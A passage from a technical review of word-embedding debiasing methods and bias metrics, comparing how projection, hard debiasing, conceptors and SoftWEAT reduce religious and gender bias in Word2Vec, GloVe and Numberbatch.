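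Individual pairs can change much more than the average pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the formula for $s'$ to calculate what share of a pair's similarity is lost when the gender direction is removed. In the Google News vectors, the share was 67 per cent for "receptionist" and "softball", but only 2 per cent for "footballer" and "football". A result for one word list may therefore not hold for another list in the same embedding, let alone in a different embedding.

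If $g$ is the same, the lengths of the word vectors don't affect their cosines after linear projection, because doubling a vector's length doubles both its component along $g$ and the rest of it. Two embeddings can therefore respond differently to projection because their words point in different directions, but not merely because one has longer vectors.

### Subtraction depends on vector length

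Subtraction, which Dev and Phillips offer as a simple baseline, takes the same vector away from every word:

$$w'=w-g$$

Subtracting $g$ lowers a vector's component along $g$ by 1, so a component of 1 becomes 0 and a component of 0 becomes −1. In the toy table, "engineer" and "carpenter" both start with a component of 1 and end up neutral. "Nurse" goes from −1 to −2, and its cosine with $g$ goes from −0.33 to −0.58, so subtraction strengthens its stereotype.

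The size of the effect depends on the vector's length $L$. A neutral word starts with no component along $g$. After subtraction, its component is −1 and its length is $\sqrt{L^2+1}$, so its cosine with $g$ is $-1/\sqrt{L^2+1}$.

| Length of the vector | Cosine with $g$ after subtraction, if 0 before | Cosine with $g$ after subtraction, if 0.3 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 | −0.59 |
| 2.9 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
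| 9 | −0.11 | 0.19 |

After subtraction, a word that leans moderately towards men would lean strongly towards women if its vector had length 1, be almost neutral at length 2.9, and keep most of its male lean at length 9. No component of a vector of length 1 can be above 1, so subtraction leaves no word with a vector of that length on the male side.

The vectors in the released files differ in length. A user on a programming forum measured the vector for "king" in the Google News word2vec file and got a length of 2.90 (*what meaning does the length of a word2vec vector have*). This is only one word, but it shows that not all of the file's vectors have length 1. Numberbatch's makers rescale its vectors to length 1. GloVe's training objective does not fix the length of its vectors, so anyone using subtraction should measure the average length in their file.

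The same forum user found that Gensim, a widely used Python library, returns the raw vector when a program looks up a word but uses unit vectors to search for similar words. A script that debiases the vectors it looks up would therefore work with the original lengths. Kocadag and colleagues loaded their vectors with Gensim, trained them further on Wikipedia text, which can change the lengths, and added them in pairs to represent a gender and a race together. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 have a sum of length 1.73, so subtraction affects the sum less than it would affect either word alone.

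Rescaling all vectors to length 1 would make the embeddings more comparable, but it discards information. *Measuring Word Significance* (2015) proposes measuring how significant a word is in a text by combining its vector length with its frequency. Dev and Phillips advise against rescaling because they think length carries information about how reliable a vector is.

Another weakness of subtraction is that its result depends on the sign of the singular vector, which is arbitrary. If $g$ is the top singular vector, so is $-g$, and software may return either. Linear projection gives the same result with both, but subtraction moves all words towards the female side with one and towards the male side with the other. It could therefore push two embeddings in opposite directions unless the researcher checks the sign.

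Subtraction can nevertheless leave neighbourhoods intact. Since $(w-g)-(u-g)=w-u$, the distance between any two words stays the same. For two neutral words with vectors of length 1, the cosine goes from $s$ to $(s+1)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.8. The order of similarities among such words therefore stays the same, although each word now has a cosine of −0.71 with the bias direction.

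### Partial projection

Dev and Phillips designed partial projection to remove more of the bias component from some words than from others. They split a word into a part along $g$ and a remainder $r(w)=w-(w\cdot g)g$, and write $\eta$ for the length of the remainder. With $\mu$ as the average of the defining word pairs, the new vector is

$$w'=\mu+r(w)+\beta(w)\,f(\eta)\,g,\qquad \beta(w)=w\cdot g-\mu\cdot g$$

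Here $\beta(w)$ is the word's own component, measured from the average. The function $f$ sets how much of it to keep, and with $f=0$ the method is equivalent to linear projection. Dev and Phillips tried three versions:

$$f_1=\frac{\sigma^2}{(\eta+1)^2},\qquad f_2=e^{-\eta^2/\sigma^2},\qquad f_3=\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\sigma}{2\eta}\Big)$$

All three shrink as $\eta$ grows, so longer vectors lose more of their bias. The table shows the share of its bias that a word keeps when its cosine with $g$ is 0.4, $\sigma=1$ and $\mu\cdot g=0$.

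| Length of the vector | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 43% | 55% |
| 2.9 | 7% | 0.1% | 19% |

With $f_2$, a word vector of length 1 would keep almost half of its bias component, while one pointing the same way with length 2.9 would lose nearly all of it. Dev and Phillips chose $\sigma=1$ by testing values on GloVe vectors they trained on Wikipedia. The best value could differ for another set of embeddings, since doubling the length of every vector has the same effect on $f_2$ and $f_3$ as halving $\sigma$.

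If all vectors have length 1, partial projection also loses most of its selectivity. Most words lie mainly at right angles to $g$, so $\eta$ is close to 1 for nearly all of them and $f$ is nearly constant: 0.25, 0.37 or 0.5, depending on the version. The method therefore removes about the same share of the component from every word. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, Sugino and Itoh (2025) set this share explicitly. They subtract a fraction $\theta$ of the component, between 0 and 1, which the user chooses separately for each category of words. A given $\theta$ removes the same share in any embedding, regardless of vector length.

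The published description of partial projection can be implemented in different ways. Dev and Phillips say they want to spare words far from the bias direction, and that a larger $\sigma$ removes bias from more words. Both statements would be true if $f$ were the share of bias removed, but in their formula it is the share kept. They also treat the added $\mu$ as a constant amount along $g$, but the formula, taken literally, adds the whole average vector and so moves every word towards the defining pairs. Kocadag and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a scalar that controls the extent of debiasing, not as each word's own component. If their program used one value of $\beta$ for all words, two words with the same $\eta$ would have the same component along $g$ after debiasing, however different their original bias.

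### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing begins with a bias subspace $B$, which can have one or more perpendicular directions. Let $w_B$ be the part of $w$ that lies in it. Bolukbasi and colleagues first neutralize the words that should carry no bias, by removing that part and rescaling the rest to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-w_B}{\|w-w_B\|}$$

They then equalize sets of words such as {man, woman}. If $\mu$ is the average of a set and $\nu=\mu-\mu_B$ is its part outside the subspace, each word $e$ in the set becomes

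$$e'=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{e_B-\mu_B}{\|e_B-\mu_B\|}$$

All words in the set now share $\nu$ and differ only within the subspace, where neutral words have no component. Each neutral word therefore has the same cosine with "man" as with "woman". If a WEAT test compares two groups of equalized words, matched set by set, with neutralized attribute words, the gap between the groups is exactly zero. This is true in any embedding, as is the zero after linear projection. A test provides evidence about the method only if it includes words from outside the sets.

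The square root is defined only if $\nu$ has a length of at most 1, so the method does not work on arbitrary raw vectors. Researchers have to rescale them first, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, which removes differences in length between embeddings.

Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "male" and "female" both lie on the female side in the Google News vectors, with "female" further along. As an invented example, suppose their gender components are 0.1 and 0.5, and $\nu$ has length 0.9. Equalizing changes the components to −0.44 and 0.44 and lowers the cosine between the words from 0.80 to 0.62. This makes their positions symmetrical, but it moves the words apart and makes "male" more gendered than it was. The more the words differ outside the subspace, the shorter $\nu$ is and the larger their new components are. An embedding in which "male" and "female" have more unrelated uses would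 therefore end up with a wider gap between them.

For religion, Schlender and Spanakis used the method from *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019), which extends the same two formulas to sets of three or more words, such as church, mosque and synagogue. Manzini and colleagues subtract the set's average from each word's vector and take the first $k$ principal components as the subspace. The choice of $k$ matters more than it does for pairs, because with $k=1$ the fraction in the equalizing formula can point in only two directions, so at least two of the three words receive identical vectors. For example, if "church", "mosque" and "synagogue" had components of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 after centring, "mosque" and "synagogue" would become the same vector. With $k=2$, all three can stay distinct.

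The word lists can also fit one embedding better than another. For gender, WEFE's list of words to exempt from neutralizing includes capitalized forms such as "Chairman" and joined phrases such as "prostate_cancer", which suit the Google News vocabulary. A lowercased GloVe file has no entry for "Chairman", so the same code would exempt and equalize fewer of the listed words there.

### Conceptor debiasing

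A conceptor is a matrix that reproduces a chosen set of vectors as well as it can while staying small. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, put the vectors of $k$ words associated with social groups into the columns of a matrix $Z$ and compute

$$C=\tfrac1k ZZ^{\top}\Big(\tfrac1k ZZ^{\top}+\alpha^{-2}I\Big)^{-1},\qquad w'=(I-C)\,w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a setting called the aperture. The matrix $C$ is a soft projection onto the directions in which the chosen words are strongest. Applying $I-C$ shrinks each of these directions without removing it completely. If $\sigma_i$ is the average squared component of the chosen words along the $i$-th principal direction, any word keeps this fraction of its component there:

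$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma_i+\alpha^{-2}}$$

A larger aperture $\alpha$ removes more of each direction. Schlender and Spanakis used $\alpha=10$ for all three embeddings, so $\alpha^{-2}=0.01$. A direction with $\sigma_i=0.01$ then keeps half of its size, and one with $\sigma_i=0.09$ keeps a tenth.

The same aperture has a stronger effect on longer vectors. The $\sigma_i$ add up to 1 for unit vectors and to 8.4 for vectors of length 2.9. At $\alpha=10$, a direction that accounts for 0.5 per cent of the total keeps 67 per cent of its size in the unit vectors but only 19 per cent in the longer ones. Making every vector 2.9 times as long is equivalent to raising the aperture from 10 to 29. Karve and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to length 1. Unless Schlender and Spanakis rescaled theirs, they debiased Numberbatch less strongly than Word2Vec at the same aperture.

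A conceptor also shrinks what the chosen words have in common. If the list is "man" and "woman" from the toy table, (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), the average squared component is 1 for gender and 4 for being a person. With $\alpha=1$, every word keeps half of its gender component but only a fifth of its person component, so "engineer" goes from (1, 4, −8) to (0.5, 0.8, −8). The method weakens the association with people in general more than the association with men. This could improve a score based on the average distance between group words and attribute words, even if the differences between groups stayed the same.

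This effect could be larger in embeddings whose vectors all share a strong common part. Mu and Viswanath (2017) describe such a common mean in *All-but-the-Top* and report that removing it, along with a few dominant directions, improved results on similarity and analogy tests. A conceptor fitted to uncentred vectors will also shrink much of that mean. Any improvement in test scores after conceptor debiasing may therefore have little to do with social bias, and it may be smaller in an embedding whose makers have already subtracted the mean.

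Researchers can use a matrix version of logical OR to combine conceptors built from separate word lists, such as pronouns and names. If two conceptors would each halve a component on their own, their combination leaves a third of it.

### SoftWEAT

Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, designed SoftWEAT to move the words for social groups and leave most of the vocabulary alone. It uses WEAT to decide what to change:

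1. Run WEAT for the groups and attribute sets, and keep the combinations whose effect size exceeds a threshold. The default is 0.6, and Schlender and Spanakis used 0.5.
2. For each group, take the first principal component of every attribute set that it is too close to, and make these the rows of a matrix $A$.
3. Find vectors $n$ at right angles to all the rows, so that $An=0$, and choose the one that lowers the WEAT scores most.
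4. Add the nearest frequent neighbours of the group's words, for example the 20 closest, to the list of words to move.
5. Shift every word on the list by the same vector, and optionally rescale the results to length 1.

The shift is

$$w'=w+\lambda(n-m)$$

where $m$ is the average of the group's words and $\lambda$ sets the strength from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=1$ the average lands exactly on $n$ and has no component along the chosen attribute directions. At $\lambda=0.5$, the value that Schlender and Spanakis used, half of that component remains. This is true in every embedding, but only for the average. Individual words keep their differences from it and can still be close to a stereotype.

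How much SoftWEAT changes the cosines depends on the length of the word vectors, because the vector $n$ that the software returns normally has length 1 in every embedding. Suppose the group's average vector has length 0.7, a component of 0.2 along an attribute direction, and no component along $n$. At $\lambda=0.5$, its cosine with the attribute direction falls from 0.29 to 0.16. If all word vectors were 2.9 times as long, it would fall only to 0.26. SoftWEAT therefore has less effect on longer vectors, unlike conceptor debiasing, which has more.

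Popović and colleagues write that relationships within a group's words stay "completely the same". The differences between the words' vectors stay the same, but the cosines between the vectors can change, as they can after subtraction. The shift can also create new bias. Popović and colleagues give the example that moving male words away from science may bring them closer to "aggressive".

SoftWEAT may move different words in different embeddings. The neighbours of "mosque" in GloVe are not necessarily its neighbours in Numberbatch, and an association may pass the threshold in one embedding but not in the other. If the threshold is 0.5, an association with an effect of 0.55 in one embedding and 0.45 in the other leads to a shift only in the first.

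## Does removing religious bias work in all three?

Conceptor debiasing lowered religious bias in Word2Vec, GloVe and Numberbatch on every measure that Schlender and Spanakis used, while hard debiasing and SoftWEAT each made at least one score worse in Numberbatch. The reductions from conceptor debiasing ranged from 38 to 99.9 per cent. Its advantage over hard debiasing comes entirely from one measure, MAC, which does not compare the religious groups with each other.

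### MAC

WEAT compares two groups at a time, so three religions need several tests. Manzini and colleagues proposed mean average cosine similarity, or MAC, as a single score for any number of groups. Despite its name, it averages distances. For a group word $t$ and a set of attribute words $A_j$, the average distance is

$$S(t,A_j)=\frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{a\in A_j}\big(1-\cos(t,a)\big)$$

MAC is the average of these values over all group words $T$ and all $k$ attribute sets:

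$$\text{MAC}=\frac{1}{|T|\,k}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{k}S(t,A_j)$$

The group words might be "church", "mosque" and "synagogue", and the attribute words "violent", "liberal" and "conservative". A MAC of 1 means the average cosine is zero, and Manzini and colleagues count any move towards 1 as a reduction in bias.

Averaging over the groups hides the differences between them. If the three group words have cosines of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 with "violent", the average is zero and MAC is a perfect 1, although one religion is much closer to "violent" than the others. If all three have a cosine of 0.2, MAC is 0.8, although the religions are treated identically. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021), Schröder, Schulz and colleagues proved that MAC can fail to detect bias when words lean towards one group on average, or when different words lean towards different groups. They add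 that it can indicate bias just because the vectors are generally close together, and they "strongly argue against using the MAC score at all". *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) still uses it as its primary measure of debiasing.

### RNSB

Sweeney and Najafian designed Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, or RNSB, to show how biased vectors would affect a simple application. They train a logistic regression classifier on a published list of positive and negative words, using the vectors under test. They then apply it to words for $t$ social groups, which should carry no sentiment, and obtain a probability $f(k_i)$ that each group word $k_i$ is negative. Dividing by the sum turns these into shares, and RNSB is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the shares are from being equal:

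$$p_i=\frac{f(k_i)}{\sum_j f(k_j)},\qquad \text{RNSB}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i\ln(t\,p_i)$$

Suppose the classifier gives three religions negative-sentiment probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Their shares of the total are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and RNSB is 0.059. If all three probabilities were 0.8, RNSB would be zero, because the score measures only how unevenly the classifier assigns negative sentiment. Its maximum is $\ln t$ for $t$ words, so scores for 3 words and for 15 words are not on the same scale. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applies RNSB to vectors for emojis with different skin tones.

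### Religious bias in the released vectors

Sweeney and Najafian calculated RNSB for the three families as released, using the most frequent words for nationalities and religions in Wikipedia.

| Group words | GloVe | Word2Vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religions | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

They describe the bias in Numberbatch as an order of magnitude lower than in the other two. That is accurate for nationalities, where the GloVe score is 61 times the Numberbatch score and the Word2Vec score is 19 times. For religions, the Word2Vec score is only 3.5 times the Numberbatch score.

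The order of the families is more reliable than the exact values. WEFE's *Previous Studies Replication* repeats the nationality test on GloVe and Numberbatch 17.06 with 15 nationalities. The results are very similar but not identical, because the program trains a new classifier each time. Researchers also train the classifier differently. WEFE by default holds back 20 per cent of the sentiment words as test data, whereas *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) trains on all of them ten times with different random seeds and averages the results.

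Schlender and Spanakis found the same order for religion, with RNSB scores of 0.260 for GloVe, 0.123 for Word2Vec and 0.023 for Numberbatch.

### Three methods on three religions

Schlender and Spanakis compared Christianity, Islam and Judaism. They extended the word sets of Manzini and colleagues by hand to 11, each with one matching word per religion, such as church, mosque and synagogue. Their attribute words follow those of Popović and colleagues. They used the Google News file for Word2Vec and release 19.08 of Numberbatch, which its makers had already debiased for religion. For GloVe, they mention Common Crawl but don't say which of its two files they used.

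They first checked that Word2Vec contained religious stereotypes by scoring analogies. An analogy's score is the cosine between the difference vectors of its two word pairs, so it is high when the pairs differ in the same way. "Cat is to kitten as dog is to puppy" scored 0.38, and "Muslim is to Islam as Christian is to Christianity" scored 0.27. "Christian is to judgmental as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.25, nearly as high as the legitimate religious analogy.

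These scores are evidence of a link between "Muslim" and "terrorist", but not of the whole analogy. Schlender and Spanakis treat 0.15 as the level at which an embedding contains a biased analogy. "Christian is to astronomy as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.27, and "Muslim is to terrorist as Jew is to clarinet" scored 0.26, although neither pairing is a familiar stereotype. "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", which Manzini and colleagues found in Word2Vec vectors trained on Reddit posts, scored only 0.07 in the Google News vectors.

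They then debiased each embedding with each method, using the same settings throughout: an aperture of 10 for conceptor debiasing, and a strength $\lambda$ and threshold of 0.5 each for SoftWEAT. The table gives their scores and the percentage change from the score before debiasing. For MAC it shows the distance from 1, so lower is better on all three measures.

| Measure | Embedding | Before | Conceptor | Hard | SoftWEAT |
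|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Word2Vec | 0.395 | 0.171 (−57%) | 0.001 (−99.8%) | 0.316 (−20%) |
| WEAT | GloVe | 0.676 | 0.063 (−91%) | 0.038 (−94%) | 0.410 (−39%) |
| WEAT | Numberbatch | 0.767 | 0.303 (−61%) | 0.004 (−99%) | 0.836 (+9%) |
| MAC, distance from 1 | Word2Vec | 0.1179 | 0.0044 (−96%) | 0.1104 (−6%) | 0.0777 (−34%) |
| MAC, distance from 1 | GloVe | 0.1677 | 0.0003 (−99.8%) | 0.1560 (−7%) | 0.1187 (−29%) |
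| MAC, distance from 1 | Numberbatch | 0.0048 | 0.0030 (−38%) | 0.0062 (+29%) | 0.0137 (+184%) |
| RNSB | Word2Vec | 0.1234 | 0.0068 (−94%) | 0.0000 (−100%) | 0.0724 (−41%) |
| RNSB | GloVe | 0.2603 | 0.0002 (−99.9%) | 0.0002 (−99.9%) | 0.0525 (−80%) |
| RNSB | Numberbatch | 0.0228 | 0.0078 (−66%) | 0.0000 (−100%) | 0.0179 (−21%) |

The RNSB scores are averages over 20 runs, each with a different random split of the sentiment words. All the RNSB reductions are significant at the 5 per cent level, but the runs varied a lot. One score fell from 0.123 to zero with a reported p-value of 0.017, which in a t-test on 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24, twice the average starting score. A single run could therefore have given a very different starting score.

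Schlender and Spanakis report the WEAT scores without any measure of spread and do not explain how they combined the results for different pairs of religions into one number per embedding. If they averaged positive and negative effects, some of the bias would have cancelled out.

### Why Numberbatch scores both best and worst

Before debiasing, Numberbatch had the most bias of the three according to WEAT and the least according to MAC and RNSB. Schlender and Spanakis call the WEAT result surprising. The measures respond to different properties of the vectors, some of which have little to do with religion.

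A WEAT effect size does not depend on how strong the associations are, so it would stay high even if the debiasing step in Numberbatch's build had weakened all the religious associations equally. The effect size can also be zero when every word is biased. For example, if each of two groups has one word that leans towards pleasant words by 0.3 and one that leans away from them by 0.3, the group averages are equal. Schröder and colleagues therefore consider WEAT insufficient for comparing the amount of bias in different embeddings.

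In *WEFE*, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez tested the same release of Numberbatch against other embeddings with nine comparisons of religious groups. They calculated the effect size and the WEAT test statistic, which, unlike the effect size, is not divided by the spread. The two column headings in their results are probably swapped, because the values near 1 look like effect sizes. In a sample result in WEFE's *Bias Measurement*, the effect size is also the larger number, at 0.68 against 0.32 for the statistic. The table below has the headings in what seems to be the correct order.

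| Embedding | Effect size | Test statistic | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numberbatch 19.08 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Word2Vec, Google News | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 1.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

On this reading, Numberbatch has almost the same effect size as Word2Vec but a test statistic 42 per cent lower. Its associations are weaker but nearly as consistent, as we would expect if debiasing had shrunk them. Numberbatch scores lower than Word2Vec on both measures whichever way round the headings belong, so its last place on WEAT in Schlender and Spanakis's test does not hold for other word lists.

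The RNSB column should be read with more caution. According to a change log at Safety CLI, a later version of the WEFE software fixed an error that could distort RNSB when the lists of positive and negative words differ in length, and WEFE's developers updated this case study's scores.

Measures of religious bias often disagree. Badilla and colleagues ranked seven embeddings by four measures, and the rankings agreed well for gender but much less for ethnicity and religion.

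RNSB also depends on the lengths of the vectors. The classifier minimizes its prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on its weights $w$. If all vectors become shorter by a factor of $L$, the weights must be $L$ times as large to make the same predictions, which multiplies the penalty by $L^2$. For $L=2.9$, the length of "king" in the Google News file, the factor is 8.4. A heavier penalty pulls the predicted probabilities closer together, which lowers RNSB. Numberbatch's vectors have length 1, so part of its low RNSB could come from their length.

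Schlender and Spanakis saw vector length affect RNSB in their own data. When they ran SoftWEAT on Word2Vec with $\lambda=0$, which moves no words, RNSB was already low. They attribute this to SoftWEAT's last step, which rescales the vectors of the religious words and their neighbours to length 1. As an invented example, suppose the classifier gives two words scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to negative probabilities of 0.82 and 0.38. If the classifier has no constant term, dividing both vectors by 2.9, which leaves their directions unchanged, changes the probabilities to 0.63 and 0.46 and lowers RNSB from 0.069 to 0.012.

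### Does subtracting the mean bring MAC to 1?

Before debiasing, Numberbatch's MAC was 0.005 from 1, compared with 0.118 for Word2Vec and 0.168 for GloVe. Speer and colleagues subtracted the mean vector when they built an earlier release of Numberbatch, and this alone could explain the difference.

Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the same component $h$ along the mean vector, and that their other parts average to zero. Subtracting the mean then changes the cosine $s$ between two words to

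$$s'=\frac{s-h^2}{1-h^2}$$

If $h^2=0.12$, close to the average cosine in Word2Vec, and two religious words have cosines of 0.22 and 0.02 with "violent", their average cosine is 0.12 and MAC is 0.88. Subtracting the mean changes the cosines to 0.114 and −0.114. MAC is then exactly 1, a perfect score, even though the gap between the two religions has grown from 0.20 to 0.23 and none of the bias has been removed.

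Subtracting the mean vector from a real embedding makes the average dot product over all pairs of words exactly zero, whatever stereotypes the vectors contain. The MAC for a particular list can still differ from 1, because religious words and attribute words can be more closely related than random pairs. The inference therefore usually holds, but it is not guaranteed.

Numberbatch's score fits this explanation but does not prove it, because its makers do not state whether release 19.08 still has its mean subtracted. Their debiasing step could also have moved religious words and sentiment words further apart. A direct test would be to subtract the mean from the Word2Vec and GloVe vectors and recalculate MAC, but Schlender and Spanakis did not do this.

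Percentage changes in MAC mean little in Numberbatch because its MAC starts so close to 1. Hard debiasing increased the distance from 1 by 0.0014, which is 29 per cent of Numberbatch's starting distance but would be less than 1 per cent of GloVe's. SoftWEAT's 184 per cent increase in Numberbatch is a change of 0.009, which is smaller than the change of 0.040 behind its 34 per cent reduction in Word2Vec.

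### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing reduced WEAT by 94 to 99.8 per cent and RNSB by at least 99.9 per cent in all three families. The method almost guarantees the fall in WEAT, because it makes matched words equally similar to every neutralized word.

RNSB falls to zero for a similar reason. After neutralizing, the sentiment words have no component in the religious subspace. The classifier therefore puts no weight on directions in that subspace, since doing so would increase the penalty on its weights without improving the fit. The words in a matched set differ only within the subspace, so the classifier gives them the same probability. The near-zero scores in the three embedding families are therefore weak evidence that hard debiasing would remove religious bias from words outside the sets.

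MAC changed by only 6 to 7 per cent in Word2Vec and GloVe because hard debiasing leaves the average similarity of the groups almost unchanged. Let $\mu$ be the average of a matched set of unit vectors, $a$ an attribute word, and $\mu_B$ and $a_B$ their parts in the religious subspace. The average cosine between the set and the attribute word goes from $\mu\cdot a$ to

$$\frac{\mu\cdot a-\mu_B\cdot a_B}{\sqrt{1-\|a_B\|^2}}$$

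If the average cosine is 0.12 and the two parts have components of 0.1 and 0.08 along a single removed direction, the new average is 0.112, a fall of between 6 and 7 per cent. Schlender and Spanakis measured about the same fall.

They suggest that hard debiasing may introduce new bias that only MAC detects. In Word2Vec, hard debiasing improved the average distance for Judaism but slightly worsened it for Christianity and Islam. But this is expected from a method that moves all three religions to a common middle position, because words that were closer than average to the attribute words move away and the others move closer.

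Manzini and colleagues found a larger change in their Reddit vectors, where hard debiasing raised MAC for religion from 0.859 to 0.934, cutting its distance from 1 by 53 per cent. Under the formula, the distance could fall that much only if religious words and attribute words leaned strongly the same way within the removed subspace. The Reddit vectors also come from Word2Vec, so the difference must come from the text, the word lists or other details of the procedure.

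### SoftWEAT

SoftWEAT reduced the WEAT score by 20 per cent in Word2Vec and 39 per cent in GloVe, but increased it by 9 per cent in Numberbatch. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that the method performs poorly because it moves only religious words and their neighbours. This could explain its small effects, but not why the score rose in Numberbatch.

The rise could come from using the same strength, $\lambda=0.5$, for all three embeddings. SoftWEAT changes short vectors, such as Numberbatch's, more than long ones, so 0.5 may be past the best value for Numberbatch. When Schlender and Spanakis varied $\lambda$ on Word2Vec, WEAT fell until $\lambda=0.6$ and then rose again, probably because a strong shift creates new associations. They did not vary $\lambda$ on Numberbatch or GloVe, so this explanation is a guess.

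Popović and colleagues found that the best debiasing strength differs between embeddings. They tested SoftWEAT on Islam, Christianity and atheism, and averaged WEAT effect sizes into a single bias level.

| Embedding | Before | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=0.6$ | $\lambda=1$ | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Word2Vec | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
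| fastText | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Of the five strengths Popović and colleagues tried, the best was 1 for GloVe, 0.6 for Word2Vec and 0.4 for fastText, so any single value would be worse than the best for at least two of the three. In Word2Vec, SoftWEAT removed more bias than conceptor debiasing at both 0.4 and 0.6, the opposite of what Schlender and Spanakis found at 0.5. The results don't show which method is better, because the two tests used different religions and Popović and colleagues applied conceptors to gender, race and religion together. Popović and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the other.

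### The case for conceptor debiasing

Schlender and Spanakis recommend conceptor debiasing because it performed well on all three measures. They report average reductions of 82 per cent in Word2Vec, 97 per cent in GloVe and 55 per cent in Numberbatch. Each figure is the mean of the percentage reductions in WEAT, MAC and RNSB, so MAC counts for a third of it. The same calculation for hard debiasing, with and without MAC, gives different results.

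| Average reduction | Word2Vec | GloVe | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor, all three measures | 82% | 97% | 55% |
| Hard, all three measures | 69% | 67% | 57% |
| Conceptor, without MAC | 76% | 95% | 63% |
| Hard, without MAC | 99.9% | 97% | 99.7% |

Hard debiasing ranks first in all three embedding families when MAC is excluded, and it stays slightly ahead in Numberbatch when MAC is included. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether one accepts MAC as a measure of bias, and there are good reasons to reject it.

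Conceptor debiasing shrinks what the religious words have in common, so it would improve MAC in Word2Vec and GloVe even if it didn't affect the differences between religions. In Numberbatch, the average cosine was already close to zero, so the method had little to remove and moved MAC only 0.0018 closer to 1.

The reductions in WEAT and RNSB are better evidence, because nothing in the conceptor formula forces either score to zero. WEAT fell by 57 per cent in Word2Vec, 91 per cent in GloVe and 61 per cent in Numberbatch. Popović and colleagues also found that conceptor debiasing lowered religious bias more in GloVe (64 per cent) than in Word2Vec (40 per cent). These results reasonably support the claim that conceptor debiasing reduces religious bias in all three families, but not that it does so by a similar amount.

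A low RNSB score can conceal a reversed bias, because RNSB does not measure the direction of a difference. In Word2Vec, the classifier was originally most likely to label words for Islam as negative. After conceptor debiasing, it was least likely to do so, which was a slight overcorrection. Hard debiasing and SoftWEAT only reduced the original differences.

The unequal reductions may also reflect the settings more than the embeddings. Rescaling alone changed the RNSB of the Word2Vec vectors, so they evidently did not already have length 1. An aperture of 10 therefore shrinks the Word2Vec vectors more than the Numberbatch vectors, which could explain part of the gap between their averages. A fairer comparison would rescale all the vectors first and then choose the aperture separately for each family.

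One would also need to measure how each method affects the rest of the vectors' meaning, which Schlender and Spanakis leave to future work. Giving every religious word the same vector would bring RNSB to zero, but it would also erase the difference between "church" and "mosque".

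## Do neighbourhoods and analogies survive debiasing in all three?

Kocadag and colleagues conclude that neighbourhoods and analogies largely survive debiasing in all three embeddings, but their scores are not enough to confirm this. They removed two stereotype dimensions from vectors for pairs of social categories, such as a gender and a race. The order of similarities between words stayed almost the same in Word2Vec, GloVe and Numberbatch, while the share of analogies completed correctly was more than four times as high in Numberbatch as in Word2Vec. They did not report scores for untreated vectors on either test, and they did not measure bias after debiasing.

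### Warmth and competence

Most debiasing methods need word pairs for one distinction, such as man–woman for gender. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023) replaced these with pairs that mention no social group. According to the Stereotype Content Model, people judge a group by its warmth (how friendly and trustworthy its intentions seem) and competence (how able it seems to act on them). If stereotypes about gender, race and age all lie along these two dimensions, removing both once should weaken all the stereotypes.

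Omrani and colleagues took 15 word pairs each for warmth and competence from published dictionaries. The warmth pairs include sociable–unsociable, honest–dishonest and genuine–fake, and the competence pairs include able–unable, smart–stupid and dominant–submissive. Kocadag and colleagues follow the same procedure. In each embedding, they subtract the negative word's vector from the positive word's vector in every pair, then take the first principal component of the 15 warmth differences as the warmth direction. They compute the competence direction the same way.

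One warmth pair in Omrani and colleagues' list is reversed, with "criminal" before "innocent". This is harmless if the analysis uses the raw differences, because a reversed difference lies along the same line, but not if the software first subtracts the mean. If 14 of the 15 differences were identical and the reversed one was their exact negative, the reversed pair would account for 93 per cent of the variation left after subtracting the mean, so the "warmth" direction would depend mostly on "criminal" and "innocent".

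### Building the compound identities

The embeddings have a vector for "woman" and one for "black", but most combinations of a gender and a race have no vector of their own. Kocadag and colleagues therefore built compound identities from about 40 gender words and 40 race words, which gave them roughly 1,600 combinations. They did this in two ways. For a gender word $g$ and a race word $r$, they either added the two vectors or joined them end to end:

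$$e_{\Sigma}(g,r)=e(g)+e(r),\qquad e_{\parallel}(g,r)=[e(g);\,e(r)]$$

The sum has 300 numbers and the joined vector has 600.

Linear projection gives the same result whether one debiases the sum or debiases the two words and then adds them. If $u$ is the direction to remove and $g$ and $r$ now stand for the vectors,

$$(g+r)-\big((g+r)\cdot u\big)u=\big(g-(g\cdot u)u\big)+\big(r-(r\cdot u)u\big)$$

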